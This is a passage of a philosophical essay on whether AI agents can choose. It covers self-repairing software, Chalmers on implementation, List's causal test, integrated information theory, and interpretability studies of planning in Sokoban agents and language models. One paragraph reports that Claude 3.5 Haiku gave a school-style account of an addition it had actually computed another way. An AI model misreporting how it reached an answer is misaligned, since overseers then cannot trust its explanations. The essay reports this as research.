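*Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* gives a different reason for thinking that organisms escape physical determination. It points out that even a complete description of the particles in your body now could not determine what you will do later, because you will respond to information that has not yet reached you. This is true, but it is also true of a thermostat, which will respond to weather that has not yet arrived. Determinism concerns the complete state of the world, including wherever that information is now.

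Whether a response is optional, in any useful sense, depends on what happens between the signal and the action. A robot that plans and one that looks up its responses in a table can have the same casing and sensors and differ only in what they compute.

### Self-copying and self-repairing software

If closure is a pattern of mutual production, software might have it. John von Neumann designed an automaton that reproduces itself on an unlimited grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its neighbours. A large pattern of squares acts as a constructor, which reads a coded description from a tape and builds whatever the tape describes. To reproduce, the constructor reads a description of itself, builds a second constructor and gives it a copy of the tape. Because the constructor copies the tape as well as following its instructions,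 the tape does not have to contain a description of itself.

Farnsworth accepts that such automata can reproduce within their own non-material domain. He objects that they cannot assemble material parts, and that they depend on a human programmer to make the first copy.

The objection about the first copy would also count against organisms. As Farnsworth (2018) himself points out, every living cell today came from the division of an earlier cell, in a chain that goes back to the first common ancestor. A tenth-generation automaton likewise comes from a ninth-generation one, and only the first automaton in the line needed a programmer.

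Copying still falls short of closure, because a machine might reproduce without being able to repair itself. But repair is not hard to program. Suppose the delivery robot's computer runs a planner, a navigator and a monitor. The planner keeps a copy of the navigator's code and restores the navigator if it fails. The navigator does the same for the monitor, and the monitor for the planner. Each process depends on another, as *aa* and *bb* depend on each other, and all three use memory, power and processor time as their food set. The group would fail only if all three processes failed at the same time.

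Jaeger, who denies that algorithms can be agents, accepts that software can have such a pattern. He says that cellular automata can produce self-producing dynamics, and that programs whose operations rewrite their own rules can capture the circular organisation of living things. He adds that AI systems do not work this way. He also cites arguments, dating back to the biologist Robert Rosen, that any algorithmic simulation of an organism must be incomplete. Even if these arguments are correct, it would not follow that only a complete simulation of an organism could choose.

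Jaeger's main objection is that a computer program does not produce the processor that runs it. In a cell, the genes specify the proteins that read them, so those proteins help produce themselves. Jaeger argues that for an algorithm to do the same, it would have to generate its own hardware in accordance with its own goals. He thinks this would take new computer architectures and much more flexible materials.

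The three processes maintain one another only on a machine whose processor people must power and replace when it fails. One could reply that a cell doesn't make its atoms or the laws of chemistry either, and that the processor might likewise be part of how a program's world works, like the rule that updates von Neumann's grid. That comparison is fair for the grid as a piece of mathematics, but not for an actual computer, because the laws of chemistry need no upkeep.

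Farnsworth is more open to autonomous software in his later paper, *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, than in his earlier one. He describes autopoiesis as a set of functions that could exist "in potentially any medium", and allows that it may be too strong a condition for autonomy. He also imagines writing the whole behavioural system of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, as an algorithm and building it in silicon. The circuits would embody the same information as the living cell's molecules. If an organism's identity lies in its information, as he argues, the material seems not to matter.

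### The case for living agents

Other biologists reject the idea that we can separate an organism's functions from its material. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) contrast organisms with hammers, which can be made of any material that does the job. They emphasize the "radical materiality" of life and conclude that agency is probably inseparable from living matter. They attribute minimal agency only to cells. A virus does not qualify, although it replicates, because it needs a host cell to do anything.

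This strong claim goes further than their evidence. All known agents consist of cells, but this does not show that agency requires cells. Potter and Mitchell, who also defend biological agency, rely on the opposite idea. They identify the organism with its pattern of activity, which persists while the organism regularly replaces its atoms.

A better argument concerns what is at stake for the agent. According to Jaeger, an organism's basic goal, which nobody gave it, is to go on existing. This takes constant work, and the organism must act to get the energy for it. An algorithm does not have to do anything to persist, since its owner can store it, erase it and load it again. *Naturalizing relevance realization* likewise calls an organism autonomous because the process that maintains its closure has to be driven from within. Soto and Sonnenschein ask who would judge whether an AI system's action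 had succeeded, the system or its creator. When the delivery robot brings a parcel late, the only loss is the owner's money.

Potter and Mitchell put this point into a broader framework of eight criteria for saying that a system as a whole causes its actions. A system can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. The last column of the table applies the criteria to the delivery robot.

| Criterion | What it requires | The delivery robot |
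|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A physical boundary, and work that keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings | Has a casing and a battery, but its structure lasts without work |
| Persistence | Lasting long enough to have effects, which organisms do by renewing themselves | Lasts passively, as a rock does |
| Endogenous activity | Starting actions from within | Present if it plans without a prompt |
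| Holistic integration | Parts so interdependent that none of them alone explains the behaviour | Limited, since an engineer can study the planner and the motors separately |
| Low-level indeterminacy | Physics that does not fix the next state | Present in its circuits, which engineers design to cancel it out |
| Multiple realisability | Many low-level states with the same higher-level effect | Strong, since many voltages count as the same bit |
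| Historicity | A structure that past success and failure have shaped | Present if it learns |
| Agent-level normativity | Outcomes that are good or bad for the system as a whole | Weak, since most of the gains and losses are the owner's |

The robot does better under Potter and Mitchell's biological theory than one might expect. They say explicitly that organisms need not be the only agents, and some of their evidence for integration has parallels in machines. They argue that a bacterium's steering mechanism is not the sole cause of its swimming, because the cell's metabolic state changes how it responds to the same chemical. The robot's battery level likewise changes how it responds to the same order.

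The robot is weakest on the last criterion, for which Potter and Mitchell rely on evolution. Natural selection favours whole organisms that survive and reproduce, so food and poison came to mean something to the organism and not to its separate parts. Potter and Mitchell distinguish a "triggering cause", such as the chemical that a bacterium detects, from the "structuring causes" that explain why the bacterium responds as it does. A robot has structuring causes too, but they include an engineer's purposes. Potter and Mitchell regard this as an account of agency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for free will.

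### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a mental capacity depends on what a system's states do rather than what they are made of. On this view, whether a system can choose depends on how it now represents, evaluates and selects its options, regardless of who built it or keeps it running.

Two cases support the view that an agent can choose without building or maintaining itself. If an engineer assembled an exact duplicate of you, molecule by molecule, the duplicate would not have built itself, but it would weigh a job offer exactly as you would. It would be strange to say that it could not choose until it had replaced enough of its own cells. In the second case, a patient depends on a ventilator, a kidney machine and a feeding tube, so other people and their machines do much of the work of keeping the patient alive. The patient can still decide whether to continue the treatment,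 and doctors usually regard that decision as the patient's own.

The duplicate is a problem for a requirement of self-construction. It is not a problem for a requirement of self-maintenance alone, because the duplicate would begin to maintain itself at once. The patient is a weaker counterexample to self-maintenance, since most of the patient's cells still make their own parts. Farnsworth (2018) can also reply that causal autonomy comes in degrees. But if choice depended on self-maintenance, the patient's capacity to decide should decline with each organ that a machine takes over, and it does not seem to.

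In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) discuss the view that an agent must define its own boundary, because if someone else defines it, we can ask who defined that person's boundary, and so on without end. They agree that an agent must be distinct from its surroundings, but they treat how it starts an action as a separate problem. In their model, a higher level of the system sets a target, feedback control moves the body until it reaches the target, and a new target starts a new movement. The higher level must follow laws of its own, but the mechanism doesn't require the system to have built itself.

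Biologists also describe agency without referring to self-production. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* compares an account based on closure with one based on behaviour, in which a system pursues a goal if it keeps reaching it despite disturbances, changing course as needed. A cheetah chasing a gazelle, for example, would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left. An amoeba hunting smaller cells behaves the same way through a different mechanism. A guided missile also behaves this way, and Fulda excludes it only because designers gave it its goal, an objection that would apply even if the missile could repair itself.

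Closure affects how easily others can control an agent. An owner who supplies a robot's electricity and spare parts can withhold them to make it obey. A robot that made its own parts would be harder to coerce and therefore freer in one ordinary sense. But a prisoner who depends on the guards for food can still decide whether to cooperate with them. Dependence limits the prisoner's options and changes their consequences, but it doesn't remove the capacity to choose among them.

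The argument about stakes is harder to dismiss. Suppose engineers enabled the delivery robot to make and replace its own parts, and running out of charge could destroy it. It would then have a reason of its own to avoid the hill. Engineers could make the original robot behave the same way by adding a large penalty for an empty battery to its objective function. Jaeger would say that the penalty is only a number imposed from outside, while the self-maintaining robot has something to lose. Failure would have different consequences for the two robots, but both would compare the same futures and reject the hill for the same reason.

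## Whether a running program causes its own actions

Comparing futures amounts to choosing only if the comparison affects what the agent does. An abstract program, a set of states and rules, does nothing by itself. A printout of the delivery robot's program, for example, would never move a parcel. A physical system has to run, or "implement", the program. Philosophers disagree about what implementation requires, and about whether the program's goals then cause anything or the hardware alone causes the agent's actions.

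### The program in the rock

On a simple definition, a physical system implements an automaton if we can pair its physical states with the automaton's states so that the two go through matching sequences. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this definition is far too easy to satisfy. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out his argument and replies to it.

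Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam assumes that an ordinary object such as a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it. Let *s*₁ to *s*₇ be the rock's states during the seven minutes after noon. If we call *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ and *s*₇ "A" and the other three "B", the rock goes through ABABABA, like the automaton. We could do the same for any other automaton that takes no input. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. If they are right, a rock runs the delivery robot's program once somebody labels its states suitably, so running that program can hardly be what makes the robot a chooser.

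Chalmers replies that the rock matches only one run of the automaton. A transition rule from state A to state B means that the system would go to B whenever it was in A, however it got there. The rock doesn't meet this requirement, because in slightly different weather it might have gone from *s*₃ to a state with no label. And if the automaton also has a rule that leads from C to D, but never enters C on this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule.

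This matters for the options an agent doesn't select. At 15% charge, the delivery robot reads its battery, scores its options and docks. Its program also determines that it would set off if the predicted chance of getting up the hill were 0.80. This part of the program corresponds to circuits in the robot that would send different commands to the motors. A device that replayed a recording of the robot's motor commands would make the same movements, but it would go to the charging point whatever the prediction. Chalmers makes the same point about a videotape of his life, which could go through the right sequence of states without being a cognitive system.

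### A stricter definition

Chalmers found that his reply needed strengthening. A clock with a dial attached still implements every automaton that has no inputs, because the clock moves reliably from state to state and the dial's settings supply as many extra states as needed. He accepts this result because such an automaton can only follow fixed sequences of states and is the wrong model for a mind. Fewer such tricks work when the automaton has inputs, but some still do. For example, one device might answer 0 to every number, while another tests whether the number is prime and then answers 0 anyway. If the first device is given a dial and a record of its inputs, it also implements the second.

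He therefore proposes "combinatorial-state automata", whose states consist of separate components, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each component must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the system must make the right transition from every combination of their values. For the delivery robot, the components include the battery level, the predicted chance of success and the value of a late parcel. The robot that looks up its responses in a table has no separate regions for the last two, so it does not implement the planner's program, although it behaves the same way.

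Even this definition admits some fakes. A system could satisfy it if each component kept a record of the whole previous state, but a system with three components would then triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers regards this as an unsolved problem for the definition, though no real rock is such a system.

Others doubt that transitions a system never makes can matter so much. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin, who found it implausible that blocking an idle connection could change what a system experiences, and Bishop makes a related argument in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers. The doubt is reasonable about experience but weaker for choice, because to say that an agent could do something it doesn't do is already to make a claim about capacities it isn't using. If an engineer cut the connection that would start the robot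 uphill, the robot would dock exactly as before, but it would have lost an option.

One computer can implement several programs at once. Chalmers therefore suggests that we attribute mental properties to a machine together with a particular automaton it implements, not to the machine alone. This fits List's view that an agent with free will is what the computer implements, not the physical device. If one processor ran the planners of two delivery robots, we would look for two choosers, both distinct from the processor.

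### Testing a stored goal

Implementation gives the program's goal a place in the machine. It does not yet show that the goal causes anything. For this, List uses a "difference-making" account of causation that he developed with Peter Menzies. A mental state causes an action if two conditionals are true:

1. If the agent did not have that state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

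In List's example of a committee vote, his intention to vote "yes" causes his arm to go up. Without the intention he would keep his arm down, and he would still raise it if he had the same intention at a slightly different moment or in a different chair.

Both conditionals are true of the delivery robot's goal, in which a late parcel is worth 0.8. The first is true because the robot would set off if the figure were 0.6. The second is true because the robot would charge again on another street, with the same goal and similar predictions. It would still charge if the figure were 0.7, so its choice depends on whether it values a late parcel at more than about 0.63, rather than on the exact figure.

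The goal also makes a difference only in combination with the robot's predictions. At 18% charge, when the chance of getting up the hill is 0.80, the robot has the same goal but sets off. So we have to either count 15% and 18% as dissimilar circumstances or treat the goal and the prediction together as the cause. List's conditionals apply more neatly to the intention that the goal and prediction produce, the selector's output "charge".

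The table changes the stored value in four robots, all at 15% charge.

| Robot | What it does if the stored value falls to 0.6 | Whether the value passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| The original planner | Sets off | Yes |
| A planner whose owner makes it charge whenever the battery is below 20% | Charges | No |
| A planner that shows the value on its screen but uses a separate figure for its scores | Charges | No |
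| A planner with a back-up that makes it charge if the selector picks anything else | Charges | No |

The test gives the right answer for the first three robots. The third shows that a machine can display a goal that has no influence on what it does. For the fourth, the test denies that the stored value caused the charging. This seems wrong, since the selector picked "charge" because of that value and the back-up never ran. Harry Frankfurt invented similar cases about people, in which a hidden controller stands ready to intervene but never has to. List could answer that the value still makes the difference to the selector's output. But because of the back-up, that output makes no difference to whether the robot charges, and causal control is supposed to extend to the action.

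The test is also quite easy to pass. A thermostat's set point makes a difference to when the heating comes on, and the entry "charge" makes a difference to what the table-driven robot does. List needs his other two conditions to exclude the thermostat and the robot.

### Whether the circuits leave anything to cause

Even for the original planner, one may object that the circuits have already done all the causing. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made an argument of this kind about minds and brains, known as the exclusion argument. Applied to the robot, it runs as follows:

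1. The robot's goal consists in the electrical states of some memory cells.
2. These states, with the rest of the circuits, are sufficient to make the motors turn.
3. An event that already has a sufficient cause does not have a second one at a higher level, unless by coincidence.
4. So the goal, as a goal, does not make the motors turn.

List replies with the idea of a control variable, a quantity whose changes lead to systematic changes in whatever we want to explain. He takes the idea from the philosophers Adina Roskies and John Campbell. The robot's exact physical state is a poor control variable because its circuits tolerate small differences in voltage. The robot would still have charged if the voltages had been slightly different, so the exact voltages fail the first conditional, whereas the value of a late parcel passes it. List adds that we usually influence people's behaviour more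 effectively by giving them information and reasons than by acting on their brains directly.

The reply is less clear-cut for a simple program than for a brain. In Campbell's version, human actions have no control variables at the physical level. The robot has an obvious one, since an engineer can point to the few memory cells that hold the value and rewrite them. But this hardly helps the objector, because the pattern in those cells is the robot's goal, described in different terms. Changing one is changing the other, so they do not compete to cause the charging.

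The exclusion argument gives no special reason to doubt that a running program causes its actions. It holds that only the physical state produces effects, and that making a difference is not the same as producing an effect. That standard is hard to apply consistently, because memory cells consist of atoms. If lower levels always exclude higher ones, the circuits don't cause anything either. People wouldn't control their actions either, because our intentions depend on neurons much as a program depends on circuits.

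Tononi and colleagues think the argument succeeds against List and anyone else who treats the physical parts as real in their own right. On such views, they say, reasons and decisions may be indispensable for explaining behaviour, but they follow from what the neurons do and cause nothing themselves. Tononi and colleagues avoid this conclusion for people by denying that the neurons exist in the relevant sense, and the same reasoning counts against computers.

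### Only what exists for itself can cause

In outline, the argument from integrated information theory has six steps:

1. The existence of our own experience is the one thing we cannot doubt, and an experience exists for whoever has it, not for an onlooker.
2. In physical terms, to exist is to have causal power, which means being able both to undergo effects and to produce them.
3. Something that exists *for itself* must have causal power over itself, and must have it as a single whole. Integrated information, written φ, measures how far this is so.
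4. Where several candidates overlap, only the one with the highest φ exists for itself. If that is a large network in your cortex, its neurons do not also exist in this sense.
5. Only what exists for itself can properly cause anything. So you raise your hand when you decide to ask a question, and your neurons do not.
6. A conventional computer as a whole has a φ of zero. So it does not exist for itself, and it does not properly cause anything.

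To find φ, we divide the system where dividing it matters least, and measure how much of its causal power over itself this destroys. Suppose that two switches each copy the other's position. Cutting the influence in either direction destroys something, so the pair is integrated. If the second switch copies the first but has no influence on it, cutting from the second to the first destroys nothing, and φ is zero. φ is also zero for any other system in which influence flows only forwards. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out, such a system can reproduce any relation between inputs and outputs, so we cannot tell from behaviour whether a system is integrated.

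*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) goes further by comparing three small networks that behave alike and also pass through equivalent sequences of overall states. Two of them each form a three-unit whole with the same φ, though one has much less internal structure. The third divides into smaller pieces.

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a system of four logic gates, called PQRS, and a simple general-purpose computer of 117 gates that simulates it. Although the two do the same thing, PQRS is a single whole with a φ above zero, while the computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Some of the computer's parts, such as its clock and memory registers, have a φ above zero, but their causal structure is unrelated to that of PQRS and would be the same whatever the computer simulated. Findlay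 and colleagues argue that the result holds for any function, and possibly even for a simulation of every neuron in a brain.

### The same program on different hardware

*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that, under the theory, a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its causal structure closely resembled that of a natural brain. Tononi and colleagues leave aside quantum computers and fully neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons.

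Suppose two delivery robots run the same planning program. One uses an ordinary processor. The other uses a chip with a separate physical unit for each prediction and value, and these units all influence one another. Both robots store the same goal, compare the same futures and recharge at the same moment. On integrated information theory, the second robot might cause its own action while the first did not. In that case computation alone would not ground choice, since both robots perform the same computation. Like organisational closure, integration would be a further condition that no program can meet by computing, though an engineer could perhaps meet it by changing the chip.

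Chalmers's account of implementation suggests the opposite conclusion. If the 117-gate computer stores the states of P, Q, R and S in four separate places and updates them correctly whatever their values, it seems to implement the same automaton as the four gates, though with more steps per update and many more parts. Both accounts treat causal structure as essential. Chalmers requires only that the right dependencies hold between the stored states, however the hardware produces them, while for Tononi and colleagues it also matters how the hardware does so.

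The fifth step of their argument is the hardest to accept. If a rock rolls down a hill and crushes an empty car, they allow us to say that the rock caused the damage, but only as a relation that exists for observers. Neither the rock nor the car exists for itself, so they call this "dust causing dust". They could say the same about the delivery robot without disputing any result of List's test. An engineer who lowered the value of a late parcel would still see the robot set off. They deny that this is genuine causation, but one could accept integrated information theory as an account of consciousness and still think that the rock genuinely caused the damage.

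The theory also has an awkward consequence for people. Suppose surgeons gradually replaced your neurons with a conventional computer that did the same work. You would go on weighing job offers and giving the same reasons for your decisions, but at some point, according to the theory, you would stop causing those decisions. This depends on the claim that an equivalent digital simulation of a brain would lack consciousness, which *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticises.

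### The dispute over the theory

Some evidence about brains fits integrated information theory. The cerebellum has many more neurons than the cortex, but people can lose it without losing consciousness. Its neurons form separate modules, and signals run mostly forwards through them. Clinical studies have found that causal interactions within the cortex break down in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia.

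In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues directly compared integrated information theory with a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and the team recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. The results counted against parts of both theories. Integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the image, but the team did not find this. Supporters of the theory stress that two of their three main predictions held, including that activity in these areas would last as long as the image.

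More than 100 academics have called the theory pseudoscience. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examined that charge in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, hoping to draw something useful from the dispute. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle.

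The theory itself gives one reason for this worry. If a system with a φ of zero can give exactly the same answers as an integrated one, then their reports about experience could not show which is conscious. Tononi and colleagues reply that we should first test the theory on people, because we have direct evidence of experience only in ourselves, and then extend it to other systems. This is a sensible way to start, but the theory departs most from its rivals when it is extended to computers, and experiments on brains support that extension only indirectly.

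Tononi and colleagues also propose testing their account of free will by comparing four ways in which a person's hand might move: by reflex, because of a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, on a passing urge, and after the person deliberates about which charity should receive a donation. They predict that the cause will lie inside the main conscious network only in the last two cases, and that it will be stronger after deliberation. A positive result would tie voluntary action to the parts of the brain that matter for consciousness. But it could not show that a computer's decisions lack causes of their own, because a follower of List could accept the same result and say that deliberation takes place in that network.

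### Whether choosing requires experience

One can reject this theory of causation and still think that only a conscious being can choose. Tononi and colleagues hold that an agent's alternatives exist only within its experience, as a "fork in the mind", so without consciousness there is nothing to choose between. Farnsworth doesn't find consciousness necessary, and List argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

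List separates free will from consciousness partly for methodological reasons. He defines free will by capacities that an observer can identify from outside, whereas consciousness is what it is like to be a subject. A "philosophical zombie", a hypothetical being that functions as we do but experiences nothing, would have goals, options and control over its actions. A passive subject that had experiences but never did anything would be conscious without free will. List prefers minimal definitions, so he does not assume that free agents must be conscious, though he adds that in practice many or most of them are.

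Human cases do not settle whether free action requires consciousness. We excuse a sleepwalker who causes an accident, but this could be because the sleepwalker is not conscious or because he does not weigh alternatives. The second reason is enough for List to deny that the act was free. To separate the two, we would need a case in which somebody deliberated normally without experiencing anything, and it is hard to see how we could recognise one.

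MacBride (2023), in *Choice Paralysis*, tries to show that List's own conditions require experience. The argument concerns the content of an agent's thoughts, meaning what they are about:

1. To choose, an agent must compare its options with its beliefs and desires, so these must have a definite content.
2. Seen from outside, content is never definite.
3. What makes it definite is the experience of thinking the thought.
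4. So an agent without experience may be unable to choose.

MacBride supports the second step with W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears the word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The evidence fits "rabbit", "rabbit part" and "rabbit stage" equally well. But speakers normally know what their own words mean. If you say that you want to make a replica of Thoreau's desk at Walden Pond, your friends may wonder whether you plan to build it there, but you know what you meant.

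The main case is a student Jean-Paul Sartre described in a 1945 lecture. The student, whom MacBride calls Pierre, had to choose between joining the Free French in England to avenge his brother and staying at home with his grieving mother. Pierre understands the thought "I love my mother" because he knows what loving her is like. Without any such experience, MacBride argues, he would not know what his own reasons meant and could remain stuck forever in "choice paralysis".

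The delivery robot shows why indefinite content would not paralyze a machine. One of its memory cells holds the figure 0.60, and we can ask whether this represents the chance of getting up the hill or of getting past a series of hill-stages. Either way, the selector picks 0.76 as the larger number, and the robot docks. MacBride also moves too quickly from List's method to the agents themselves. List studies agents from outside, but it doesn't follow that an agent has to interpret its own thoughts from outside, as the linguist interprets "gavagai".

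A more modest version of the argument survives. If nothing settles what the robot's states are about, perhaps it only selects a number, and we regard this as choosing to charge rather than deliver. The robot would then lack options in the full sense, even though its wheels turned. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Michael Tye would answer that causal links with the world give a state its content. The robot's figure rises and falls with the slope and the charge, and it affects whether the robot drives uphill. MacBride rightly objects that such links always leave many interpretations open. But the robot needs the same route and the same battery whether we interpret its state as "hill" or "hill-stage", so the links seem definite enough for the decision it has to make.

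MacBride acknowledges that the argument works only if experience is what fixes content, a view known as phenomenal intentionality theory. Anyone who accepts this view has a reason to deny that an unconscious machine chooses, whatever hardware it runs on. That reason concerns List's first condition, whether the machine has beliefs and desires at all, and not whether they cause what it does.

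## Present AI agents measured against the requirements

An engineer wrote the delivery robot's options, predictions and values into its program, so we know that it compares futures. Most AI agents today run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers ("weights") that training adjusts. Nobody wrote a planner into these networks, and good behaviour doesn't prove that training produced one, because a large enough lookup table could produce the same behaviour. Researchers therefore look for plans inside the network and alter them to see whether the behaviour changes.

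### Plans inside a box-pushing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no simulator or explicit world model. It does three rounds of computation before each move.

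The researchers used linear probes to look for plans. These are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate as it kept computing.

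To find out whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route's squares as ones the agent would never use, and the long route's first square as the agent's next step. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they had altered. In levels where the agent had to push a box along one of the two routes, it pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81% of cases. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in only 4% to 34% of cases. The represented route therefore affects what the agent does, just as the value of a late parcel affects what the delivery robot does.

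In one example, the agent first represents an obvious route, which turns out to be blocked, and then replaces it with a longer one. It never represents both routes at the same time.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found two rival routes in a network at the same time. They worked out from the weights how a network of the same design makes its plans. It has 96 "channels", each of which is a grid of numbers laid over the board, and 59 of them store future moves. When the researchers erased what these 59 had stored at the previous step, the rate at which the agent solved levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The network makes a plan as follows:

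1. It marks possible moves next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one down and then right, the other right and then down. At first both routes were active in the network at about the same strength. Within two steps, the slightly stronger one had eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that a trained network can represent an alternative and then discard it.

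However, the network doesn't score its routes the way the delivery robot does. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, but the channels don't represent a route's length. The network usually picks short routes because its marks spread only a few squares per round, so a short route connects the box to the target first. If two routes tie, a slight bias in the weights decides between them. Taufeeque and colleagues still compare the strength of the marks to an action value, since it carries favourable and unfavourable information along a route and determines which route is chosen. The comparison seems fair, though this competition between routes is a cruder kind of evaluation than the one Farnsworth describes.

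### Words planned in advance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and could in principle do so without planning the rest of the sentence. Rhyme is a convenient test of whether it plans ahead, because a writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word will often get stuck.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, they found active "features" (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas) for both "rabbit" and "habit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the new line ended in "habit" when they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature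 for the rhyme. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a different planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

In this case the model represented an alternative it didn't use, since "habit" was already active and the model used it once "rabbit" was removed. But representing a candidate word is much less than representing a future. The experiment doesn't show that the model had worked out a line ending in "habit" and judged it worse.

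Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They point out that a probe could predict the later outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting takes no planning. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and earlier words that fit it. In one test, the model must complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before the noun.

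The tests used Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off the features for the planned noun made the models worse at this. In cases the models had got wrong, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, but multiplying random features did not help. When writing rhyming couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time but seldom planned far ahead.

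Hanna and Ameisen selected planning features by their connection to the expected noun, so their method would have missed a rival noun such as "bookkeeper", which would have required "a".

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models use the information about a coming rhyme that they hold at the line break. They compared 14 openly available models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at that point. Ma and Rui then copied the network's internal state at the line break from a run whose first line ended in, for example, "fear" into a run whose first line ended in "fright". If the model relied on a plan stored there, its second line should now rhyme with "fear".

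This worked in up to 63% of attempts with Gemma-3-27B and hardly ever with the other 13 models, including a Llama model more than twice as large. Those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line as they wrote. The 63% figure is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast between the models is large. It shows that probes in general can find information about a network's future output that the network doesn't use.

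Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?* (2026), which covers 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They "steered" the models by adding to their internal activity, which changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. This result may be compatible with the other two. Steering shows that a model can write towards a rhyme that researchers have inserted, but the model may not normally choose a rhyme so early. Ma and Rui raise the same doubt about their own result for Gemma.

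All of these models are smaller or older than those behind the leading agents. Larger Qwen models planned more in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, so stronger models may well plan further ahead.

In one respect, a language model always represents the options it doesn't choose. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, including "a" when it writes "an". But this probability measures how well the token continues the text and is not a prediction of what would happen if the model chose it.

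### Reasoning in writing

An agent built on a language model can also write out its options before it acts. If the delivery robot's planner were a language model, it might write that delivering now has a 60% chance of success, that charging first has a 95% chance but makes the parcel late, and that it will therefore charge. This text contains the rejected option and its predicted result, which is more than the rhyme studies found inside a network. The text can also affect the decision, because a language model takes what it has already written as input for what it writes next.

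We could change 60% to 80% in the text and see whether the robot sets off, to test whether the text decides the action. If it still charges, the written figure is like the value that one of the earlier robots showed on its screen but didn't use.

Models can misdescribe how they reach an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Anthropic's researchers found that one part of the network estimated the sum at about 92 while another worked out that it ended in 5. Together, these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model gave this explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have influenced it, whereas reasoning that a model writes before answering might.

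Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, draws a bolder conclusion from written reasoning, that language models show features of compatibilist free will. Porter gave models moral dilemmas and then added complications, such as a personal relationship or social pressure. The models adjusted their choices in response to new information and to inconsistencies in their earlier decisions. These changes are reasonable evidence that the considerations in a prompt affect a model's verdict, which is one thing compatibilists look for, but weaker evidence that the model reached its verdict by the weighing it described. Porter's framework also attributes "psychological discomfort" to a model that detects an inconsistency, which no written answer could establish.

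### How Voyager finds something to do

An agent may compare options well and still owe its goals to somebody else. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a popular example of an agent that sets its own tasks. It plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, make tools and explore. The language model GPT-4 does most of the work:

1. Voyager sends GPT-4 a description of the character's situation, including its health, its position, what it is carrying, what is nearby and which tasks it has completed or failed.
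2. GPT-4 proposes the next task, such as making a wooden pickaxe.
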